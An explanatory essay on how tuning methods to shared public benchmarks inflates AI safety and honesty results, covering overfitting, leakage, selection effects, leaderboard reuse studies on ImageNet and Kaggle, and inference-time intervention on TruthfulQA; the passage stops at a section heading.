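# Judging rival AI safety claims tuned to the same benchmark data

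## How tuning to a shared test weakens a result

AI safety researchers develop methods for making language models behave better, such as adding instructions to a prompt, training the model further, or filtering requests before the model answers. They compare these methods by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. When the benchmark is public, the people who build a method can run it on the test, look at the score, change something and run it again as often as they like. Adjusting a method based on data, by hand or automatically, is called tuning, and each version tried is a variant. Two methods tuned to the same benchmark are hard to compare, because their developers have already used the scores that would normally help researchers choose between them.

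Suppose two groups want to make a model more honest, and both use a public test of 1,000 questions on which the model alone gets 50% right. After some months of adjustment, the first group reports 53% and the second 54%. A method's gain is its score minus the score of the same model without the method, so the gains are 3 and 4 percentage points. The first group mentions in an appendix that it tried 20 variants, and the second that it tried 100. Whether a reader should believe that either method works, or that the second works better, depends on how the groups used the test.

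### Training, validation and test data

To keep test scores trustworthy, machine learning researchers have long divided their data by purpose. They fit a model to the training data, adjusting its internal numbers until it does well there. They use validation data to choose between versions, such as two wordings of an instruction or two strengths of a filter. They use the test data only at the end, to score the final version.

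A test is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and some of those sampled will happen to suit a given method while others won't. If researchers fix the method before seeing the test, these accidents cancel on average, so the score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new cases of the same kind. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. Researchers can also use one fresh test to evaluate many methods. Hardt and Recht explain in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that for k methods, all fixed in advance, and n questions, the largest error grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). This guarantee no longer holds once a test score influences the design, because researchers then keep changes that happened to suit the sampled questions, and the score tends to overstate performance on new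 cases.

This problem has long been known. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called the practice "training on the testing data" and observed that it often goes unnoticed until new samples turn up. A later textbook, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, advises keeping the test set in a vault until the analysis is over. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. Some rankings held up surprisingly well under this adaptive reuse (repeated use of one test set, with each new variant designed after seeing earlier scores), but the absolute scores did not.

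A group that picks its variant on the public benchmark and then publishes that variant's score on the same benchmark has used it as validation data, whatever its label. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers could take the published score as an answer to either of two questions: which variant looked best on these particular items, or what performance to expect from rerunning the same tuning and using the resulting variant on new cases. The answers are the same without tuning but differ with it, and a reader who wants to use the method needs the second.

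Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using eleven openly available models and two tuning tools. They compared two reporting rules. One scored the winning variant on the same questions used to pick it, and the other repeatedly picked a winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half. The same-question score was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average in all four combinations of subject and tool. A little of that gap is a real difference in quality, because picking on only half the questions yields a slightly worse winner. Their headline figure is larger, 3.06 points for random search on mathematics, but they measure it against a rule that spreads its choice almost evenly over all the retained variants. Most of those 3 points therefore come from the winner being better than the other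 variants, and less than one comes from luck.

### Overfitting, leakage and selection effects

Overfitting, leakage and selection effects can each inflate a score. They have different causes and need different fixes, though people often call any inflated score "contaminated".

Overfitting means fitting quirks of the data at hand that do not recur in new data, and repeated tries are enough to cause it. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models of the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, a program scored them on a small set of selection questions, and the best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also scored the outcome on 600 questions that the loop never used. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries by topic, loops with 16 selection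 questions raised the score on those questions by 12.5 points, but accuracy on the 600 fresh questions fell by 0.6 points. Across four pairings of model and task, the final selection score exceeded fresh accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

When an instruction is overfitted, its score rises on the tuning questions but stays flat on fresh ones. This gap narrows as the tuning set grows. Fresh data corrects the problem, and even a modest amount helps. Hu and Tang used a tenth of the loop's nominal budget to score the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions, and the reported gain was no longer biased on average. But a single check of that size was still off by about 6 points, and they estimate that distinguishing a gain of a few points from noise takes a few hundred questions.

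Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test items, answers or close copies get into the data from which a model or method learns, and it can happen without repeated tries at the test. If a language model is trained on much of the web, its training data may well include a public test and its answer key. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a standard example. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same type. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) interpret this gap as a likely sign of contamination and add that contamination can occur even when developers act in good faith.

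The fault is also common outside language models. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found it in 17 scientific fields, where it affected 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on their website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Errors of this kind can determine which of several rival methods appears best. An early draft, Kapoor and Narayanan's *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), used civil war prediction as a case study of pitfalls in machine learning. Several papers in top political science journals had claimed that complex models beat the simpler and much older technique of logistic regression, but the claims did not reproduce.

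When test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score drops sharply on new questions of equal difficulty. Enlarging the test does not help if the extra questions have leaked too. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions unpublished and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay accepts that some models have already trained for the test, and proposes training every model on the same practice material just beforehand so that all are equally prepared.

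A selection effect is the bias that comes from keeping or publishing only the best of several results. It can arise even when every method was fixed in advance and no model has seen the answers. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied it on public leaderboards, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Their snapshot of that leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied at the top on 79.2%. They drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the entries again on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After rescaling, they estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the top score. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

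Selection can also happen before a score reaches a leaderboard. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. It compares their published scores with the scores a range of plausible prompts would give, and most of the published scores lie above the median of that range. The paper calls this prompt hacking and stresses that it doesn't require bad intent, because a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

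The signs of a selection effect are that the published result is near the top of its own spread, its lead shrinks on a rerun, and the number of results is not reported. Researchers can address this by publishing the number of tries with all their scores, correcting the winner's score for its rank, or using a longer test. Xu and colleagues calculated corrections for the top entry on 14 benchmarks. These ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two above 3 points were both for tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the excess in the winner's score takes about four times as many tasks.

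The right fix depends on the fault. A private test keeps its questions out of training data and prevents developers from tuning to them, but the winner's score is still too high because it partly reflects luck. A longer test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the answers have leaked. In practice the faults also overlap. For example, a developer who tries twenty settings on the benchmark and publishes the best one has overfitted and selected at the same time.

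### The expected best of many useless variants

Suppose nothing the two groups tried has any effect, so every variant has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. A variant's score on the 1,000 questions will usually still differ from 50% by luck, depending on which questions the test contains. The typical difference is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

One variant therefore scores 50% on average, but the best of several is expected to score higher. For k variants with independent errors, the expected best score is 50% plus s × c(k), where s is the standard error and c(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around a video-understanding model, uses the same formula for the score of the best version so far. c(k) is 1.87 for 20 variants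 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the expected best score is about 53% for the first group and 54% for the second, which is what they reported. The second group's one-point lead is what testing 80 more useless variants would add on average.

| Useless variants tried | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, error correlation 0.5 | Chance that the best gains 3 points or more, independent errors |
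|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 51.3% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 53.0% | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| 100 | 54.0% | 52.8% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 53.6% | nearly 1 |

A common shortcut replaces c(k) with √(2 ln k). Hu and Tang warn that it holds only for large k. At 20 variants it gives 2.45 instead of the true value of 1.87, which would overstate the luck by almost a third. The shortcut still shows that the excess rises quickly over the first few tries and very slowly afterwards.

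Assuming independent errors overstates the excess, since twenty wordings of one instruction will mostly get the same questions right and wrong. If every pair of errors has correlation r, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance r × s² and a private part with variance (1 − r) × s². The shared part raises or lowers all the variants together, so on average it adds nothing to the winner's score. Only the private parts produce the excess, which is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). For the best of 20, it falls from 3.0 points to 2.1 at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.9 at a correlation of 0.9. Hu and Tang's measurements imply a correlation of roughly 0.40 to 0.56 between the errors in the measured gains of sibling rewrites, which reduces the excess by only about a quarter to a third.

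Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. The expected share is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the private error variance. If true quality has a standard deviation of about 1 point and private error has one of 1.6 points, the share is about 29%. The best of 20 variants would then score about 3.5 points above the average variant, and about 1 point of that lead would carry over to new questions. In Hu and Tang's data, with 16 selection questions, the share that carried over ranged from 1% to 51%.

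A gain can be less noisy than a single score because the method and the bare model answer the same questions, and only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. For small gains, the standard error is roughly √(q / n), where q is the fraction of such questions. It is again 1.6 points when q is 25%, and 0.7 when q is 5%. Readers can seldom calculate this themselves because few papers publish answers question by question. Many papers also omit any measure of uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

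### Evidential weight as a likelihood ratio

The possibility that luck produced a high score is not enough reason to dismiss it, because a good method would also produce a high score. The strength of the evidence depends on how much better one explanation predicts the result than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the method works by its probability if the method does not work. A ratio of 1 means that the result should not change anyone's mind. Philosophers disagree about whether data that shaped a hypothesis can also support it, but the likelihood ratio at least lets us calculate how much tuning weakens a result.

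If we treat the bare model's 50% as exactly known, a single useless variant gains 3 points or more with probability of about 0.029. Suppose that a method that works shows such a gain 80% of the time. For one variant fixed in advance, the gain is then about 28 times as likely if the method works as if it is useless (0.80 / 0.029), which is strong evidence that it works. For the best of 20 useless variants, the probability of such a gain is 1 − (1 − 0.029)^20, or about 0.44, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

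A good method also gets 20 tries, so its chance of gaining 3 points or more is higher than 80%, but correcting that figure changes the ratio little. The chance cannot exceed 1, and the best of 20 independent useless variants gains 3 points or more with probability 0.44, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3. After 100 tries, the ceiling for the same gain is 1.06. The second group's result has the same 2.3 ceiling as the first group's despite its larger gain, because the best of 100 useless variants gains 4 points or more with probability 0.44. Correlated errors make the first group's result somewhat stronger evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, the probability that its best useless variant gains 3 points or more drops to about 0.23, and the ratio at the 80% rate rises to about 3.4.

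How far a ratio should move a reader's opinion depends on the reader's starting odds, because the odds after the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio. Someone who gives a new method one chance in five of working (odds of 1 to 4) should move to about 87% after a ratio of 28, but only to about 31% after a ratio of 1.8. One chance in five is not an especially pessimistic starting estimate. In Hu and Tang's loops, after the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction, between 4% and 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

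The same arithmetic shows that some gains are too large to be plausibly explained by picking the best of 20 useless variants. A gain of 6 points on this test is nearly four standard errors, and the best of the 20 would reach it with a probability of about 0.0015. At the 80% rate, the ratio would still be above 500. Leakage could still explain a gain of that size, and so could a long search in which each variant builds on features that raised the previous one's score by chance.

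### What is different about safety tests

All of this applies to any benchmark, but safety benchmarks have further problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) documents them in a review of 210 safety benchmarks. An ordinary benchmark measures how well a model does a task, whereas a safety benchmark has to judge how much harm the model might do, so a more capable model can score worse. In the paper's example, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2 but may still rate as less safe, because GPT-2 can't help anyone design a weapon.

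Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the benchmarks use fixed, predefined data, which helps in comparing methods but also makes the benchmarks easy to tune against. In 79%, the main or only measure is the proportion of items passed or failed. The arithmetic above applies exactly to such proportions, but they count all failures equally, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity. On a 1,000-item test, a method that fixed 40 mild failures and introduced 10 grave ones would score 3 percentage points higher. Testing on enough fresh questions could confirm that gain, but it would not show whether the method had made the model safer.

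Pass rates also leave out how often people make a given kind of request. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the frequency of each topic in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of the test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). But because hate and toxicity are more common in the conversations, the estimated rate of unrefused requests is about six times as high for that topic (roughly 7 per 100,000 queries) as for self-harm (roughly 1). A group that tunes for the average pass rate has no reason to consider this difference.

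The most serious finding for tuned methods may be that 81% of the benchmarks test only predefined, known risks, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 benchmarks search for new instances of risks that researchers already understand, and 7 test for risks beyond those. Fresh data in the statistical sense means new items of the same kind as the old ones, so a filter tuned to a list of jailbreaks can pass a test on prompts that played no part in its design and still fail against a type of attack missing from the list.

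## Image-recognition and Kaggle rankings that survived heavy reuse

Even when heavy reuse of a test distorts its scores, comparisons based on those scores can still mostly hold. The best evidence comes from two 2019 studies, one of image-recognition benchmarks and one of competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. In theory, the results could have been much worse, and researchers have since proposed several explanations for why they weren't.

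### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures, and a model's score is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models to both for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew pictures from the same larger collection, and two of the researchers labelled them using the instructions originally given to paid students. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick out those showing a named object. They mixed original pictures with the new ones to see how often workers selected each kind. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and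 10,000 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues then ran dozens of published models on the old and new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the top model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Either overfitting or harder pictures could explain the drop. To tell these apart, they compared models from different years. The models with the highest old scores, mostly the later ones, tended to lose the least. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Overfitting should have made later models lose the most, because their developers had seen more earlier scores.

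Tuning could still have done harm despite those slopes. Harder pictures spread out the scores of models that were bunched near 100% on the old test, which alone could push the CIFAR-10 slope above 1. Recht and colleagues also note that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope unchanged. Their results do rule out the more damaging possibility that progress on the old test had stopped carrying over to new pictures.

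The models ranked in almost the same order on both ImageNet sets. AlexNet, the oldest well-known neural network in the comparison, was 64th on both, and the later ResNet-152 was 21st on both. At the top, the leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first. These two had been 0.4 points apart on the old set, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. The result therefore supports comparisons between models that are several points apart, but gives little support to a lead of half a point.

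Most of the drop seems to come from how the researchers chose the new pictures. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labelled versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool, which differed in how often workers had selected the pictures. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score on the version meant to match the original, but 2.1 points above it on the version with the most often selected pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later remeasured the selection rates and corrected a statistical bias in the matching. This left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained, give or take 1.5 points. Any increase in the old scores from overfitting must fall mostly within that remainder.

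### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle avoids the problem of matching difficulty. It usually divides each competition's test items at random into a public part and a private part. Participants submit answers for all the items without knowing which part each belongs to, and they see only their public score until the competition ends. The private part therefore serves as fresh data from the same source.

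Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, looking most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In most of these 34, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely. Its public and private test sets each had about 249,000 items, far more than any safety benchmark discussed so far.

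In five of the 34 competitions, the public scores were clearly too high on average. One of the five had not split its items randomly. Three had a public or private part of about 200 items or fewer, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse, but call for broader study before treating this as a firm rule.

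They also found some signs of mild overfitting. In one of the four largest accuracy competitions, the public scores of the top 10% of submissions were about a point too high. In all four, differences too large for an idealised model of chance to explain were most common among the top 10% and least common among each team's first submission. This pattern is consistent with teams slowly adapting to the public items, although the model ignores how similar many submissions are.

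Roelofs and colleagues compared scores in the Kaggle study and deliberately left out rank changes, because nearly tied submissions can swap many places through noise alone. They still concluded that overfitting had not overturned the competitions' findings about which submissions were among the best. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, makes a stronger claim about rankings, describing the study as showing that public scores predict the private rank order remarkably well.

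Individual places in a ranking are much less reliable. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the ten submissions with the best public scores in a Kaggle photo-quality competition, using the 8,400 private items. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. Deliberate tuning can also move a team several places. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle particle physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, in which the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. By its own account, the team had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

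*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring, concluding that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its examples are the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores. These show that overfitting occurs, but the survey by Roelofs and colleagues is better evidence of how common it is.

Safety benchmarks also tend to give developers more information than Kaggle does. Kaggle participants see their scores but not the answers, while developers using a public safety benchmark can usually read every question and study every failure. ImageNet is the closer parallel because most researchers developed their models on a set with public labels.

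### How feedback alone can produce a high score

These results were surprising because the error could have been much larger. The earlier formula for the largest error, √(log k / n), holds only if researchers fix all k variants before seeing the n test items. If each variant can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n). For 5,000 variants and ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 pictures, the first formula gives 1.3 percentage points and the second gives 32, ignoring constant factors.

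Blum and Hardt show how someone could reach the larger error without learning anything about the task. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a participant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. About half the lists will score above 50% by luck, typically by about 0.6 points. For each question, the participant then submits the answer that most of these 500 or so lists give. Each list is only slightly more likely than chance to be right on a given question, but a majority vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list scores about 61% on average, compared with 52.6% for the best single list, but it would score 50% on new questions.

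This attack is almost entirely non-adaptive, because the participant could write all 1,000 lists in advance and use the scores only in the final vote. When Blum and Hardt simulated it with 4,000 public and 8,000 private answers, the public score kept improving with more submissions, while the private score stayed near chance. A developer who combines many components because each one slightly raised the benchmark score is doing something similar, though the components usually have some real value.

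### Why ordinary tuning did less damage

One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made mistakes independently. This correlation shrinks the best-of-k excess and weakens the voting attack, since a vote among such similar models adds very little.

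By standard theory, ImageNet's test set can score about 257,000 models to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, if the models are fixed in advance. Accounting for similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also prove a better bound for adaptive reuse, but it requires that every model a researcher might test resembles one of a fairly small set. This is plausible for twenty wordings of one safety instruction, but less so for a search that covers filters, retraining and new prompts together.

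Overfitting to a reused test set is also harder when there are more possible answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that the number of scores an attacker needs to reach a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of answer classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but rules out only one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Their best attack on ImageNet used an existing model to narrow each picture down to its two most likely labels, and it added only about 3 points after receiving 5,000 scores.

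Having many classes can't fully explain why the rankings survived heavy reuse, because 40 of the 120 Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure mainly for yes-or-no predictions. That explanation would also offer little reassurance to developers of safety filters, which often only label a request as harmful or harmless.

A third explanation concerns how researchers use scores. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the old record. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and does the following for each submission:

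1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden answers.
2. Compare it with the best score published so far.
3. If it is higher by more than the step size, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again and reveal nothing else about the submission.

The Ladder works because few submissions set a record. With a step of 1 point, the published best score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Even with no minimum step, only seven or eight of 1,000 lists of coin flips would set a record on average, so the attacker would have only those to combine instead of 500. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n test items, the error in the published best score grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). Again ignoring constants, this bound for 50,000 items is 5.5 points after 5,000 submissions and 6.8 after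 5 million.

They also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step in advance. It publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality competition. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant.

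Kaggle and ImageNet didn't use the Ladder. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may still get much of its protection if they check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best. Safety researchers who keep every change that raises the score by half a point don't get this protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder itself can overfit severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls, because each account has its own record. The same could happen if cooperating groups shared their feedback.

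These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full account to combine several of them. Recht and colleagues said their experiments gave little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, the reusable holdout, in 2015. In their best-known version, when a researcher asks how a model does on held-out data, a program compares the model's training and held-out scores. If they roughly agree, the program returns the training score. If they don't, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added. The noise limits how much any single test item can affect the answers, so the researcher learns little about individual items. Feldman and colleagues explain that noise of this kind reduces the worst-case error from about √(k / n) to about k^(1/4) / √n, or from 32 points to 3.8 in the ImageNet example.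 Ordinary test sets with exact scores still remained the norm.

### Small tests and automatic tuning

The reassuring results come mostly from large tests and from people choosing what to try next. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) studied automatic tuning on much smaller tests. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to predict which settings to try next. They ran 250 rounds of tuning on each of 48 classification datasets and repeated the whole process 100 times. Most of the datasets had no more than 500 validation items.

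To separate adaptive overfitting from the luck of picking the best result, they averaged over all the settings proposed in a given round, not just the winners. On 41 of the 48 datasets, they found evidence that later proposals were more overfitted than earlier ones. Luck and adaptation together inflated the scores of the final settings by about 3 points on average. Datasets with more than two classes were less affected by adaptation, as Feldman and colleagues had predicted.

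A small test can be overfitted even if it is kept secret. The ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract reasoning puzzles, used a private test of only 100 tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on these tasks by 2024. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items. Many safety tests also have far fewer, so the Kaggle results are weak evidence that their scores would remain reliable after heavy reuse.

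### Several criteria and many records

The Ladder argument depends on everyone agreeing on what counts as a record. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines what happens when a benchmark measures several things and users weigh them differently. Safety methods are a natural case because they should block harmful requests without refusing harmless ones or making the model less useful.

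One of their examples can be adapted to harmful compliance and over-refusal. Suppose method A lets through 10% of harmful requests and refuses 90% of harmless ones. Method B fails on 40% of each, and method C lets through 90% of harmful requests but refuses only 10% of harmless ones. A is best for someone who cares only about harm, C for someone who cares only about over-refusal, and B for someone who weighs them equally. If the methods are submitted in that order, each sets a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that supports all weightings has to reveal something about all three.

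Allouah and Duchi prove that this can remove the Ladder's advantage. For a fixed level of accuracy and a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows only with log k, but it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches a threshold proportional to log k, the required test size grows with √k, as it does when an organiser must report an accurate score for every submission. This holds even if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model and gives no scores.

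Much of the difficulty comes from letting users combine criteria in any proportion. If they compare methods on one criterion at a time, the √k penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They chose two existing models per benchmark and generated thousands of random rules for deciding which model should answer each prompt. Because they had both models' scores on every item, they could score each rule without running a model. They then combined the promising rules by majority vote, much as in the coin-flip attack.

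They compared two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a rule's overall score only when it set a new record. Richer feedback revealed a rule's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They then checked the results on held-out items and repeated the experiment with 250 random splits of the data. A false winner is a final combination that ranked first against the original models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

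| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap in points, richer / single | False winners, richer / single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |
| Average | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95% / 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile across trials, so the gap was smaller than the averages of 8.4 and 4.1 points in about nine trials out of ten. The false-winner rates cover all 250 trials. No final combination ranked first on the held-out items, so every first place on the reused items was false.

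The amount of feedback explains much of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, richer feedback revealed the scores of an average of about 1,018 random rules per trial, compared with about 2 under single-score feedback. Requiring a minimum improvement helped much more under single-score feedback. With a minimum of half a point, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell from 56% to 8% under single-score feedback, but only from 93% to 67% under richer feedback. Larger minimums reduced false winners further, but minimums that were too large also hid real improvements.

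The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench. The groups in the earlier honesty example tried only 20 and 100 variants, and few human developers would submit thousands of random combinations. A safety benchmark with three criteria would have fewer criteria than any of the four tested, but one that reports harm separately for violence, fraud, self-harm and several other categories would have about as many. A developer who sees all these scores can keep any change that improves one of them, and can later choose a weighting that ranks the final method first.

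Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check whether the improvements persist on fresh data. The ImageNet study included the fresh-data check, but only for a single overall score, so it doesn't show whether rankings also survive when developers tune to many criteria at once.

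## Honesty methods tuned to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA

Research on making language models more honest has relied heavily on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions and is far smaller than ImageNet. Several groups have used the same questions to build methods and to evaluate them. One reported gain exceeds 30 percentage points, far more than luck in picking the best variant could produce. It is harder to tell how much of such a gain carries over to other material, and whether the method that leads on TruthfulQA also leads elsewhere.

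### What TruthfulQA measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often language models repeat popular misconceptions, using short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. That counts as false because the test uses a literal standard of truth. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 that they expected some people and models to get wrong.

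TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. A human participant's answers were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time. The best GPT-3 set-up scored 58% and 21%. Because judging by hand is expensive, they also trained a GPT-3 model to label answers as true or false, an approach that became standard. This automatic judge agreed with the human labels 90–96% of the time, even for models whose answers were missing from its training data.

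The test also has a multiple-choice version. In its original form, researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, without showing it the options together. Under the MC1 scoring rule, the model gets a question right if the best true answer is the most probable. MC2 is the share of the total probability that falls on true answers.

TruthfulQA has no training set. Lin and colleagues did not intend the questions to be used to train a model or as examples in a prompt. For their own baselines, they also ruled out using the questions to tune prompts or settings. They suspected that a model given examples from the test would look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

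### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that they could use a model's internal activity to tell true answers from false ones, even when the model then wrote a false one. They wanted to use this signal to change what the model writes, so they needed labelled examples of true and false answers, which they took from TruthfulQA.

They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a model Meta released in 2023. Such a model processes text in layers, and each layer contains components called attention heads, which combine information from different words. Each head outputs a list of numbers. The method has six steps:

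1. Turn the 817 questions and their reference answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.
2. Run the model on each pair and record every head's output at the end of the answer.
3. For each head, train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell true pairs from false ones using only that head's output.
4. Keep the heads whose probes do best on pairs held back from training.
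5. For each of these heads, find the average output for true answers and for false answers. The direction from the false average to the true average is the head's truthful direction.
6. While the model writes a new answer, push each chosen head's output in its truthful direction before every new word.

The push is α × σ × θ, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and an α of 15 for their first experiments. Most heads carried little information about truth, but the best probe correctly classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs.

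The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. It rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In a separate comparison on plain LLaMA-7B, with only 5% of the questions available for fitting, it rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. A push in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's score by less than a point, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the model. Pushing too hard lowered the score because the model answered "I have no comment" too often.

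The push cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. When LLaMA-7B was asked where it never stops raining, it named the rain forest without the push and the desert with it.

### Fitting and testing on the same 817 questions

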